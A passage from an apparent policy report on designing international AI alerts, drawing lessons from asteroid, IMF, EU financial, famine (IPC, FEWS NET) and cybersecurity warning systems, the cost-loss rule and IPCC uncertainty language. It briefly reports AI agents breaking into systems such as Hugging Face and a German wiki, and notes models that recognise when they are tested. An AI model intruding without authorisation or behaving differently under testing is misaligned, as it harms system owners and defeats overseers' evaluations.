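The most obvious fixed threshold for AI alerts is a test result. For example, governments could agree to issue an alert whenever an AI model could break into a simulated hospital network in more than half of its attempts. IAWN's 1% threshold for asteroids is the probability of the disaster itself, whereas a test score measures only what a model can do in a test. To turn that score into the chance that a real hospital will lose its systems this year, somebody would have to estimate how many people can use the model, what they want and how good the hospital's defences are.

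There is no agreed method for estimating the probability of harm from AI test scores. Gravity acts on every asteroid in the same way, which is why three centres using different software put one asteroid's chance of impact at 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.1%. AI researchers looking at the same test scores could disagree far more widely about the danger. In September 2026, the UN's Panel declined to give any probability of a severe loss of control.

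The scores can also be disputed, because models may have memorised the answers or may recognise that they are being tested, and because the software around a model affects how it behaves. When the best models score near the maximum on a test, the test no longer separates them well, just as Japan's quick magnitude estimate in 2011 could not distinguish between the largest earthquakes.

Access may be the hardest problem. At least 63 observatories and other instruments supplied observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4, and none of them needed anyone's permission. The developer of an unreleased AI model, however, decides who may test it and when. A developer that knows the threshold could also choose tests that keep its model just below it, or delay a test that would set off an alert.

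A confirmed incident would be a firmer basis for a threshold, because it requires no forecast. The rule could borrow from the nuclear convention and apply when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a computer system in another country. In the Medicare case, the rule would have applied about five weeks earlier if it accepted the developer's word instead of waiting for the victim's.

A rule that looked only at where the victim was based might have missed the best-known AI incident of the year, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States. The nuclear convention's wording could have covered it, since the convention includes states that an accident "may" affect and Hugging Face has users all over the world. The agents that hijacked a German wiki would easily have met the rule, but few governments would want an emergency message about a wiki. An AI trigger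 would need some equivalent of IAWN's 10-metre threshold, such as a minimum number of affected organisations or a list of essential services.

Test scores could still be used the way astronomers use level 1 of the Torino scale. A high score would prompt specialists to examine a model quickly, while they still could, without a public warning that disaster was likely.

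## What do financial, famine and cybersecurity warnings show about secrecy and pressure?

Bank customers, governments and hackers respond to warnings, and their response can make the danger worse or get the sender into trouble, whereas a warning about an asteroid doesn't change its path. Financial institutions therefore share some of their most serious warnings only privately, and security researchers keep software flaws secret until a fix is ready. Famine analysts publish their findings, and several governments have reacted by attacking the analysts' methods, demanding a retraction or ending cooperation.

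### A warning for fifty people

In September 2007 the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. The next morning, customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The bank was already in serious trouble, but the news made its position much worse. A public warning that a bank is weak can cause it to fail, because every customer wants to withdraw their money before the others do.

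The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, gives its most sensitive warnings in private. During the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF to set up an Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Twice a year, the two organisations describe unlikely events that could do great damage. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains that the exercise looks for weaknesses that could set off a crisis and doesn't try to predict one.

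About 50 finance ministers and central bank governors hear the presentations. Zettelmeyer's *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance* (2018) reports that each of the IMF's 24 country groups gets two seats and that nobody hands out written material. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) gives two reasons for the secrecy: officials speak more frankly, and outsiders can't mistake a remote danger for the IMF's main forecast.

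The IMF's team works outside the normal review process and reports only to the organisation's second-in-command. The FSB first sends its presentation to a committee of its members, any of whom can object. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance* found that the FSB's presentation seemed to prompt less discussion, partly because many in the audience already knew the material. Working outside normal review probably also helped the IMF's team raise unusual subjects, such as the possible rise in American protectionism it discussed in April 2015.

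The evaluators' main example of a success is from April 2013, when the IMF's team warned that poorer countries could suffer when the US central bank ended its policy of very cheap money. A month later, the bank hinted that it might start doing so, and investors pulled their money out of countries such as India and Brazil, an episode known as the "taper tantrum". This danger became a regular theme in the IMF's public report on financial stability only afterwards.

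Secrecy only partly explains this outcome. Zettelmeyer notes that the team had presented the danger as a medium-term one, so ministers had no reason to expect it within weeks. In a G20 briefing note that same month, which it later published, the IMF had also warned of a sudden reversal of investment. Fewer than a third of IMF members had direct access to the confidential session, and even in countries whose minister attended, most senior officials never learned what the speakers had said.

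### Why the IMF missed the 2008 crisis

The IMF created the exercise because it had given few clear warnings before 2008. As late as April 2007, its main message was optimistic. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues, 2011), an investigation for the IMF's evaluation office, concluded that a lack of data was not a core reason for the failure. Staff had figures on borrowing and risky investments but ignored or misread many of them.

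The investigators put more weight on groupthink. Most of the staff were economists with similar training who believed that markets would discipline banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a major banking crisis. They were also reluctant to challenge American and British officials, who had better access to banking data and many excellent economists of their own. Several senior staff said that voicing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and that opinions therefore drifted towards the middle. Maria Ressa described a similar drift among the 40 members of the UN's AI Panel, but attributed it to the need for agreement rather than fear.

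The IMF already had a procedure for spotting countries at risk of a crisis, and it worked fairly well. But the IMF applied it only to emerging economies, although some senior staff and board members had suggested including rich ones as early as 2003. Some senior staff later told the investigators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 the IMF tested a new version of the procedure on data from 2006, and the United States, Britain and Iceland came out as high-risk. The result is less impressive because the designers already knew what had happened.

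The effect of direct political pressure is less certain. Lamdany and colleagues wrote only that political constraints "may have also had some impact". In a newspaper column, Sheng (2011), a former financial regulator in Hong Kong, pointed to staff who had told the investigators that "you are owned by these governments". The IMF (2011) disputed parts of the report. Its staff replied that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses but had misjudged their importance to the financial system as a whole.

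On either account, the staff never wrote a clear warning, so no government had to suppress one. The Early Warning Exercise partly addresses this by letting a small team raise alarming risks in private. It does less to reduce the reluctance to criticise a powerful member in public.

### Choosing between private and public

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which brings together the EU's central banks and financial supervisors, can warn privately or publicly. EU regulation requires it to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk to the financial system. It then decides case by case whether to publish the warning. At least two-thirds of its voting members must take part in this decision, and the ESRB must first inform the Council, where the EU's governments sit, early enough for them to react. It must also tell the recipients in advance, and they have the right to publish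 a reply.

The ESRB can add a recommendation with a deadline to a warning. Recipients must then report what they have done and justify any failure to act, a rule often called "act or explain". A government that receives only a warning can legally ignore it without responding.

The ESRB can increase pressure gradually by issuing a warning first and a recommendation later. In February 2022, it sent warnings about overheated housing markets to five countries, including Hungary and Slovakia (European Systemic Risk Board, *ESRB issues new warnings and recommendations on medium-term residential real estate vulnerabilities*, 2022). It sent recommendations to Austria and Germany, which had received warnings in 2016 and 2019. It also published an assessment of how well other countries had followed its 2019 recommendations. These steps were years apart, which is acceptable for house prices but would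 be too slow for risks from an AI agent.

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices, the European Systemic Risk Board (2022) issued its first general warning about the financial system. It named three severe risks: businesses and households unable to repay their debts, a sharp fall in asset prices, and bad loans at banks. The board feared that all three could occur together and make one another worse. It adopted the warning on 22 September 2022 and published it a week later. According to EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning*, officials had heard beforehand that issuing it carried a risk.

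No panic followed the warning, and the EU had no financial crisis that winter. The warning may have been unnecessary, banks may have prepared because of it, or a mild winter and falling gas prices may have prevented a crisis. The text was also too general to cause a run on any one bank, since it named no institution and its main request was that banks and supervisors keep preparing. A warning this broad is safer to publish than one about Northern Rock, but it gives each reader less to act on.

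### When does hunger become famine?

Famine warnings are public, and the main system for them has numerical thresholds. UN agencies, charities and regional bodies jointly run the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which ranks areas from Phase 1, where most people can get enough food, to Phase 5, famine. An area is in famine when all of the following are true:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
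- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight and height, or at least 15% judged by the circumference of their upper arms.
- Hunger, or hunger combined with disease, kills at least two in every 10,000 people each day, or four in every 10,000 children under five.

If analysts have clear evidence for only two of the three criteria but judge that the third is probably met, they can declare famine "with reasonable evidence". Before the IPC announces a famine, a small group of outside experts, the Famine Review Committee, checks the analysis. UN officials described it to Inter Press Service as an independent quality control.

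The third condition means that famine can be declared only once many people are already dying. In a district of 100,000 people, the threshold is 20 deaths a day, a rate of more than 7,000 a year. A famine declaration is therefore much closer to an assessment than to an alert, although the press and donors often treat it as the first warning.

Before the 2011 famine in Somalia, public and largely correct warnings were not enough to make governments act. Forecasters, including the US government-funded famine early warning network FEWS NET, had warned of a severe food crisis since the second half of 2010, but donors gave most of their money only after the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 more people than usual died between October 2010 and April 2012. UN officials have often said that half of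 the victims had died by the time of the declaration.

Checking the thresholds requires people to visit families, measure children and count graves. Armed groups or armies that control the roads can prevent this and so delay a finding, whether or not they mean to. In June 2024 the Famine Review Committee declined to endorse a FEWS NET finding that famine might well have begun in northern Gaza that April, because it considered the evidence too uncertain and contradictory. The Washington Examiner's *UN-backed monitor declares famine in Gaza for first time* reported that in August 2025 the IPC again left the North Gaza district unclassified because it had too little evidence about the people there. Conditions may be worst in the places surveyors can't reach, but readers can easily mistake an unclassified area on the map for good news.

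### The report that FEWS NET withdrew

In November 2024, FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* warned that famine would follow if the near-total blockade of food continued. On 23 December, FEWS NET reported that the area had very probably passed the thresholds for hunger and malnutrition. The next day, the American ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly called the report irresponsible. FEWS NET removed it within hours, according to Jewish Insider (2024). PBS's *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* reported that the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded FEWS NET, confirmed it had asked for the withdrawal.

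Lew objected that the report relied on outdated population figures. He put the number of civilians left in the area at 7,000 to 15,000, according to the Palestine Chronicle, while FEWS NET had assumed 65,000 to 75,000. USAID gave the same reason for the withdrawal.

Such a finding depends heavily on the number of people. PBS reported aid groups' claim that only about a dozen trucks of food and water had got through since roughly October. If each carried 20 tonnes of food and the period was 80 days, that comes to 43 grams per person per day for 70,000 people, which is too little for anyone to survive on for long. For 10,000 people, it comes to 300 grams, which is still well below what an adult needs but could keep many people alive for months. A real calculation would also have to include stored food and the people who left during those weeks. So Lew had a serious point about the data, but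 it didn't show that people had enough to eat.

Critics objected mainly to how the report disappeared. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, told Common Dreams that the purpose of such an office is to have experts judge famine "untainted by political considerations". FEWS NET could have left the report online with a note that the population figure was in dispute and corrected it when better data arrived, much as WHO handled its mistaken Ebola case in Kinshasa. Because the report was instead removed at the request of its funder, the US government, outsiders could not tell whether the removal was a correction or censorship.

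Because FEWS NET depended on one government, it went offline for months after the new US administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025. The freeze was not a response to the Gaza report, but it stopped FEWS NET's warnings about every other country too.

### The disputed famine finding of August 2025

On 29 July 2025 the IPC issued an alert that the worst-case scenario of famine was unfolding in Gaza, but stated that this was not a formal classification. On 22 August it declared famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, the district around Gaza City. The Food Security Cluster's *Famine confirmed* (2025) reports that over half a million people in the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic conditions. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) endorsed the famine classification in its fifth review of Gaza.

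Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office called the finding a lie. Israel accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% to get the result it wanted, choosing data selectively, and ignoring the food entering Gaza. It also argued that the IPC had not shown enough deaths to support its finding. Israel demanded a retraction a few days later.

The IPC replied that it had not changed its rules. Its manual had for years included the 15% threshold for arm measurements, which surveyors use where they can't weigh and measure children properly. This answer is convincing because anyone could look up the rule and earlier analyses had used it elsewhere.

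The objection about deaths is harder to dismiss. Gaza Governorate had roughly 900,000 people, so the famine threshold was about 180 deaths a day, but Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole war. The analysts answered that the ministry's count missed many people who died at home or whose hunger had made an illness fatal, and that the system for recording deaths had largely broken down. They had inferred the death rate rather than measured it, which the "reasonable evidence" category allows. The finding may still be sound, but it rests partly on expert judgement.

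The IPC did not withdraw its report, and no single government could have ordered it to. The heads of four UN agencies supported the report the same day in WHO's *Famine confirmed for first time in Gaza* (2025). In December 2025, two months into a ceasefire that let in more food, the IPC announced that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

In the summer of 2024, the IPC identified famine in a camp in Darfur, one of only a handful of such findings listed in Al Jazeera's *What has led to a famine being confirmed in Gaza?* That December, just before the IPC reported that famine had spread, Sudan's government tried another form of pressure by suspending its participation and accusing the IPC of undermining Sudan's sovereignty. The IPC published anyway, but it needs governments' permission to survey their populations, so it can't risk many such disputes.

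### Secrets with an end date

Cybersecurity experts have a stronger reason for secrecy than economists do, because a detailed description of a software flaw also shows attackers how to exploit it. They have therefore developed a custom called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix, and the two publish the fix and the description together. If the maker takes too long, the researcher may publish the description anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

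The deadline is essential because a company that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to pay to fix it. OpenAI followed the first steps of this custom in July 2026, when it told a software maker about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited.

Deciding whom to tell about a security flaw before it becomes public causes trouble. In June 2017, Google's researchers told Intel about serious flaws in its processors, later named Meltdown and Spectre, which became public the following January. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had informed some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it informed the US government. In 2021, an Alibaba engineer told the volunteers who maintain Log4j, software that companies worldwide use, about a dangerous flaw in it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business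 because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

Organisations that must share a secret need rules for passing it on. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol for this. It is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams, and the current version dates from August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people whom the sender names, or who are in the room |
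| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender chooses a message's label, and recipients need the sender's permission to share the message more widely than the label allows. The labels have no legal force of their own, but they work because a team that leaks a RED message will probably not receive another. They are quick to use, and a sender can issue the same warning in two versions, such as an AMBER one with technical details and a CLEAR one that only tells people to install an update.

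EU law allows for incomplete evidence by requiring reports in stages. Under the NIS2 Directive, important organisations such as hospitals and power companies must send a first message within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. It need only say whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours they must add a first estimate of the severity, and within a further month a final report on the likely cause. The directive calls the first message an "early warning", but in this report's terms it is a notification because it goes to an authority. The authority should reply within 24 hours if possible, and it must inform other affected EU countries where appropriate.

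From September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to follow the same 24-hour and 72-hour steps when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. It also lets authorities delay sharing a report with other countries if the details are too dangerous to circulate before a fix exists.

The first step is due much sooner than most of the AI reporting deadlines, and the law can require this because the step involves so little. Staged reporting removes the excuse OpenAI gave in the Medicare case, that its investigation was unfinished. But a company must write to officials on the day its engineers are busiest, and the officials may receive more thin reports than they can read.

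### Who is left outside?

Secrecy is easiest to defend when it is brief and limited to particular details. In the hypothetical case of AI agents breaking into hospitals, publishing the exact method on the first evening could help imitators, while announcing that the intrusions are happening would help them very little. If the agents run on a company's own servers, the company can stop them within hours, and the details can then be published. If they run on an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, there may never be a fix for the model itself, and a rule requiring silence until one exists could keep hospitals uninformed indefinitely.

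Countries that don't receive warnings suffer most of the harm from secrecy. A ministry that never hears of the intrusions will leave its remote logins open. The Early Warning Exercise excludes most countries' ministers, and NIS2 requires authorities to inform other EU members but not countries outside the EU, such as Kenya. The excluded countries often have the fewest experts of their own.

A private warning is also easy to ignore. If a finance minister hears about a danger in a closed session and does nothing, neither parliament nor voters can ask why. But when the ESRB publishes a recommendation and concludes that a recipient has ignored it, the European Parliament can invite the ESRB's chair to explain that conclusion in public. Governments ignored public warnings about Somalia too, but journalists and aid agencies could at least show afterwards who had known what, and when.

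Coordinated disclosure handles this conflict better than the Early Warning Exercise because everyone involved knows when the secret will become public. The IMF sets no such date. It reuses some of the exercise's topics in later reports and speeches, but neither the ministers nor the countries that weren't present can count on a warning becoming public.

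## How can speed be weighed against rigour?

Financial supervisors, famine analysts and tsunami centres must decide how much evidence they need before they warn anyone. Weather forecasters have a formula for this, the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of taking precautions with the loss they would prevent. It shows when weak evidence justifies a warning and when it is better to wait for another check. Nobody knows most of the numbers the rule would need for AI, but a worked example shows which of them matter most. Medical researchers have measured how often faster methods lead to a different answer.

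### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that precautions against a danger cost C, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Without precautions, a real danger causes a loss L, and with them it causes none. If the probability that the danger is real is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as:

p > C/L

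In *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article for the European weather centre ECMWF, Palmer and Richardson consider a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss. This user should act whenever the forecast chance of bad weather is above 10%, even though at 11% bad weather usually won't occur.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply the same reasoning to the fable. If the sheep a wolf would take are worth 50 times as much as the work lost by running up the hill, the villagers should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 2%, even though nearly all of their runs may be for nothing. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake was perhaps to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

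A sender who follows the rule will therefore knowingly cause many false alarms. Each one may reduce trust in the sender, and the rule leaves out that loss unless the sender includes it in C.

The ratio C/L also differs between recipients. A clinic can close a remote login for an afternoon with little disruption, but a stock exchange may not be able to. An international body that publishes its estimate of p lets each recipient apply its own threshold, whereas one that only issues an instruction to act imposes the same threshold on everyone.

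### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An international body receives 1,000 reports of possible AI dangers, of which 20 (2%) are real. Its check catches 80% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases. It therefore flags 16 of the 20 real dangers and 98 of the 980 harmless cases, or 114 reports in total. A flagged report has about a 14% chance (16/114) of being real.

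The figure is low, even though the check is right most of the time, because harmless cases are so common that a tenth of them far outnumber the real dangers.

The body now runs a second check on the 114 positive reports. This check is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors. On average it flags 12.8 of the 16 real dangers and 9.8 of the 98 harmless cases, so the probability that a report flagged by both checks is a real danger rises to 12.8/22.6, or about 57%.

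Suppose a real danger would cause 20 units of avoidable loss. Sending a restricted technical notice to security teams causes 1 unit of loss in staff time and disruption, so it is justified if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A public alarm causes 10 units of loss because many more people stop what they are doing, which raises the threshold to 50%. One positive check puts the probability at 14%, which is enough to justify the notice but not the alarm. A second positive check justifies the alarm by a small margin.

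The total costs for all 1,000 reports, including the losses from dangers that the body misses, show how much the choice matters:

| Policy | Technical notice | Public alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Never send | 400 | 400 |
| Send after one positive check | 194 | 1,220 |
| Send after two, if the delay does no harm | 167 | 370 |
| Send for every report | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A public alarm after a single check costs three times as much as never warning anyone. A notice issued after one check prevents more than half of the total cost, and a second check improves on this only slightly.

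### What does waiting cost?

That small improvement is calculated as if the second check took no time. In practice, some of the damage will happen while the body waits. Here, d is the share of the avoidable loss that can no longer be prevented because of the delay.

Sending a notice about each of the 114 positive reports at once causes a loss of 114, or 1 per notice. If the body waits for a second check, it sends only 22.6 notices, which saves 91.4. But the check wrongly clears 3.2 real dangers, at a loss of 20 each, or 64 in total. Waiting therefore saves 27.4 before counting the delay. The notices about the other 12.8 real dangers go out late. If each delay causes a fraction d of the loss from a missed danger, the delays add a loss of 12.8 × 20 × d, or 256 × d. Waiting is better only if d is below about 11%.

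If the damage builds up evenly over ten days, the body must finish the second check within about 26 hours. If intruders do most of their damage on the first night, no second check will be fast enough. The body can also send the notice immediately, run the second check afterwards and withdraw the notice if the result is negative.

It is right to hold the public alarm until the second check is done, however long that takes, because at 14% the alarm would cause more loss than it prevents. Even after two positive checks, the alarm saves only 30 units compared with never warning, so it is no longer worth raising if the delay lets more than about 12% of the avoidable loss occur.

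The example also assumes that each message is the only one available. If a notice has already gone out and prevented half of the loss, a public alarm can prevent only the remaining 10 units. Since the alarm also costs 10, it would have no net benefit even if the danger were certain. Public alarms are therefore most useful when security teams can't deal with the danger for everyone else, as with faked calls to voters just before an election.

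### Where the numbers fail for AI

Nobody knows the base rate, which the example sets at 2%. It depends on who reports and what they think is worth reporting, and a new reporting law could change it suddenly. If only 0.5% of reports were real, one positive check would raise the probability that a report is real to about 4%, too low even for a notice. If 10% were real, it would raise it to 47%, almost enough for a public alarm.

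Uncertainty about the base rate is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the body only needs to judge whether the rate is high enough to justify acting. Under these assumptions, a notice after one positive result makes sense at any base rate above about 0.7%. Experts who can't agree on whether the true figure is 1% or 5% may still agree that it is higher than that. The case for a public alarm is more sensitive to the estimate, because it needs a base rate above about 1.5% even after two positive checks, and few people would be confident that the real figure was 2% rather than 1%.

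The accuracy of the checks is just as uncertain. A laboratory can try a new virus test on hundreds of patients whose infection status it already knows, but there have been too few confirmed AI emergencies to establish that a check catches 80% of them.

Shared errors are probably the most dangerous problem, because they make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the second check wrongly flags half of the 98 harmless cases that fooled the first one, instead of a tenth. Two positive results then give a probability of about 21% instead of 57%, and the public alarm is a mistake. This could easily happen with AI. Two institutes may rely on logs from the same company, or run similar tests on a model that can detect when it is being tested. A newspaper and a government may both repeat one researcher's claim. The body should check where a second confirmation came from before counting it.

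Some losses are also impossible to price. If experts believe that a runaway AI agent could do 10,000 times as much damage as a notice costs, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and almost any rumour would justify a notice. But the rule can also make people too relaxed. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540*, a set of lecture notes, cautions that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below a client's threshold even though the catastrophe would ruin the client. The rule minimises average costs over many decisions, so someone who might not survive a bad outcome has good reason to act earlier than the rule implies.

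Even so, the rule is a useful test of consistency. An official who refuses to send a notice at a probability of 14% is in effect claiming that the danger would do at most about seven times as much harm as the notice, and colleagues can ask whether she believes that.

### How slow is thorough science?

Most of what makes science reliable takes time, including a second check. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has one of the slower review processes. The IPCC (2024) explains in a factsheet that experts comment on the first draft of a report, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments then comment on the final draft of the summary for policymakers and approve it line by line at a meeting. Authors must respond in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments.

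According to the IPCC, governments approved the outline of that report's volume on physical science in September 2017 and finalised the text almost four years later, on 6 August 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic accounts for part of that time; for example, it led the IPCC to extend one round of comments by almost six weeks. By comparison, ChatGPT did not yet exist four years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

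The IPCC's long process makes its summaries hard for governments to disown later, because they have approved every line, but it also gives them many opportunities to cause delay. In October 2025 they were still arguing about the timetable for the next assessment (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Many wanted the main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to comment.

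Before the UN set up its AI Panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a faster procedure, in which working groups of 15 to 20 experts would write reports on urgent topics as needed. A group would publish a preliminary draft as soon as two-thirds of its members approved it, and a final version after consulting a central committee. The Panel likewise published its brief on the Hugging Face breach early, as an "advance unedited version", but without a voting rule.

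### Shortcuts in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on what shortcuts do to conclusions. In a systematic review, reviewers try to find all the research on a question and combine the results. This takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, according to *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). A rapid review leaves out or shortens some of the steps and usually takes a few weeks to six months, according to the tutorial *Rapid Reviews*.

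Marshall and colleagues tested the effect of the shortcuts by recalculating the main results of 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for thorough work, as if each review had used a quicker method. The mildest shortcut was to use only studies listed in PubMed, a free database. This hardly changed the result in 81% of the reviews, but in about 10%, the estimated effect changed by more than a fifth or no usable data remained. Relying on the largest trial alone was much worse, changing the estimate by at least 30% in a third of the reviews. In a survey that Marshall and colleagues cite, 556 policymakers and writers of medical guidelines were typically willing to accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer.

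A changed number doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened ways and asked the original authors whether their conclusions would have changed. Depending on the method, 8% to 27% of conclusions changed, including those that only became less certain. With the better methods, about 2% would have been reversed. Shortened searches are therefore more likely to make a conclusion less certain than to reverse it.

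AI incidents may be harder to review than these results suggest. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) had three people each carry out rapid reviews on three topics. All six reviews of cancer treatments reached the same conclusion as the full Cochrane reviews. On the third topic, whether giving poor people cash improves their health, two of the three reviews found too little evidence to conclude anything. The database search had found only 7 of the 21 relevant studies, because the rest were in reports outside academic journals or in journals that PubMed did not list. Evidence about AI incidents is similarly scattered across company statements, blog posts and leaked logs, so a quick search of the academic literature would miss most of it.

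Some shortcuts in rapid reviews are worse than others. Haby, Barreto and colleagues, in *What are the best methods for rapid reviews of the research evidence?*, concluded from 87 reviews and studies that using a single database, excluding older research and having only one person select the studies were all likely to increase the risk of bias. *A bespoke rapid evidence review process engaging stakeholders*, an account of a COVID-19 evidence centre in Wales, cites an experiment in which one person reading abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies and two people missed 3%. Even a body with a single evening to write an alert has time to have a second person read the abstracts.

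No rapid review can help in the first days of an AI incident, when there is no research to summarise yet.

### Preprints in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers took a different shortcut by posting thousands of preprints, which are papers that no journal has yet reviewed. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) followed 152 preprints of clinical trials from 2021. By October 2022, journals had published 119 of them, typically about six months after the preprint. More than half had changed in some way, such as in the outcomes measured or the analysis, but the main conclusion had changed in only two. The benefits of speed could be large. Bai and colleagues note that doctors adopted the drug dexamethasone as standard treatment based on a preprint, before the journal article appeared.

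Evidence from the first months of the pandemic looks less reassuring. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints with the journal articles published by the end of April 2020. A main conclusion had clearly changed in 17% of the COVID-19 papers and 7% of the others, although only one paper in the sample contradicted its preprint. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* covered 139 studies with several versions and found that 24% had changed the conclusion in their abstract.

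The kind of research may explain the difference. By 2021 Bai and colleagues could look at randomised trials, the most reliable design, while the early papers included many quick studies of other kinds. The first reports on a new AI danger will probably resemble the papers of early 2020.

All of these comparisons also make preprints look somewhat better than they are, because they mostly leave out papers that no journal accepted. Bai and colleagues found that trials with a high risk of bias were less likely to be published. A conclusion that survives peer review can also still be wrong. But the results support publishing early and correcting later, as long as readers can tell which version they are reading.

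### How to state uncertainty

A fast message is less likely to mislead people if it shows how weak its evidence is. The IPCC has the best-known method for this. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to use two separate scales. Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "unlikely" at most 33%. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

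The two scales measure different things. A gambler can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing on heads. An expert who has no idea whether an AI agent is behind an intrusion might also say "50%", but would mean only that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore told authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

In the imagined case of AI agents breaking into hospitals, an alert on the first evening could state with high confidence that intrusions are virtually certain to have occurred. It could state that AI agents are likely to be responsible, but with low confidence, because the only evidence comes from one company's logs. It could add that two of the nine experts consulted suspect a criminal gang using ordinary tools, and that the sender will withdraw the claim about AI if logs from the other hospitals show that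 a person carried out the intrusions.

This would depart from the IPCC's practice in one respect. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally wanted authors to give a probability only when their confidence was high. That is sensible for a report that governments will use for years, but the recipient of an alert can't compare p with C/L if nobody provides a p. Experts who are unsure can give a wide range instead. In the worked example, base rates between 0.5% and 10% gave probabilities between 4% and 47% after one positive check. Almost all of that range is above a 5% threshold for a notice, and all of it is below a 50% threshold for an alarm, so the experts could agree on what to send without agreeing on the probability.

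Recording dissent saves time because members don't have to settle every disagreement first. The UN's AI Panel looks for wording that all of its members can accept, which may take weeks. Morse and colleagues proposed that the Panel's main report should include every credible position, and that governments that disagreed could add a footnote instead of blocking the text. However, a company or government that dislikes an alert will quote the dissenters first. Publishing the disagreement is still better than hiding it, because journalists would probably find out anyway.

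Groups also tend to become overconfident as they discuss a question. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, so that the first confident speaker doesn't influence everyone else's. They also asked for a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each finding. In an alert, two or three sentences would be enough to let outsiders notice if two apparent confirmations came from the same source.

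### Precaution and its price

Some people would argue that when the possible harm is grave enough, governments should not wait for estimates of its probability before acting. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992. The declaration states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

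*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, and it applies the precautionary principle to AI. Lawyers generally accept the principle as part of international environmental law, and some consider it binding on all states as customary law. Applying it to AI goes further, since the Rio Declaration's version is about damage to the environment.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems should have a limited legal status, lists three conditions for using the precautionary principle. There must be scientific uncertainty about a harm, the harm must be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing must carry a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures. The third condition nearly restates the cost-loss rule. It is hard to apply because it requires comparing p × L with C, and under the first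 condition p is uncertain.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this difficulty in the debate about whether AI systems could suffer. People who favour precaution propose cheap protective measures for any system whose probability of being sentient is above a threshold, but the estimates are too uncertain for anyone to be confident which side of the threshold a system is on. Many early reports of AI dangers would raise the same problem. The precautionary principle can therefore rule out the argument that nobody may act until the science is settled, but it can't replace an estimate of how likely the danger is.

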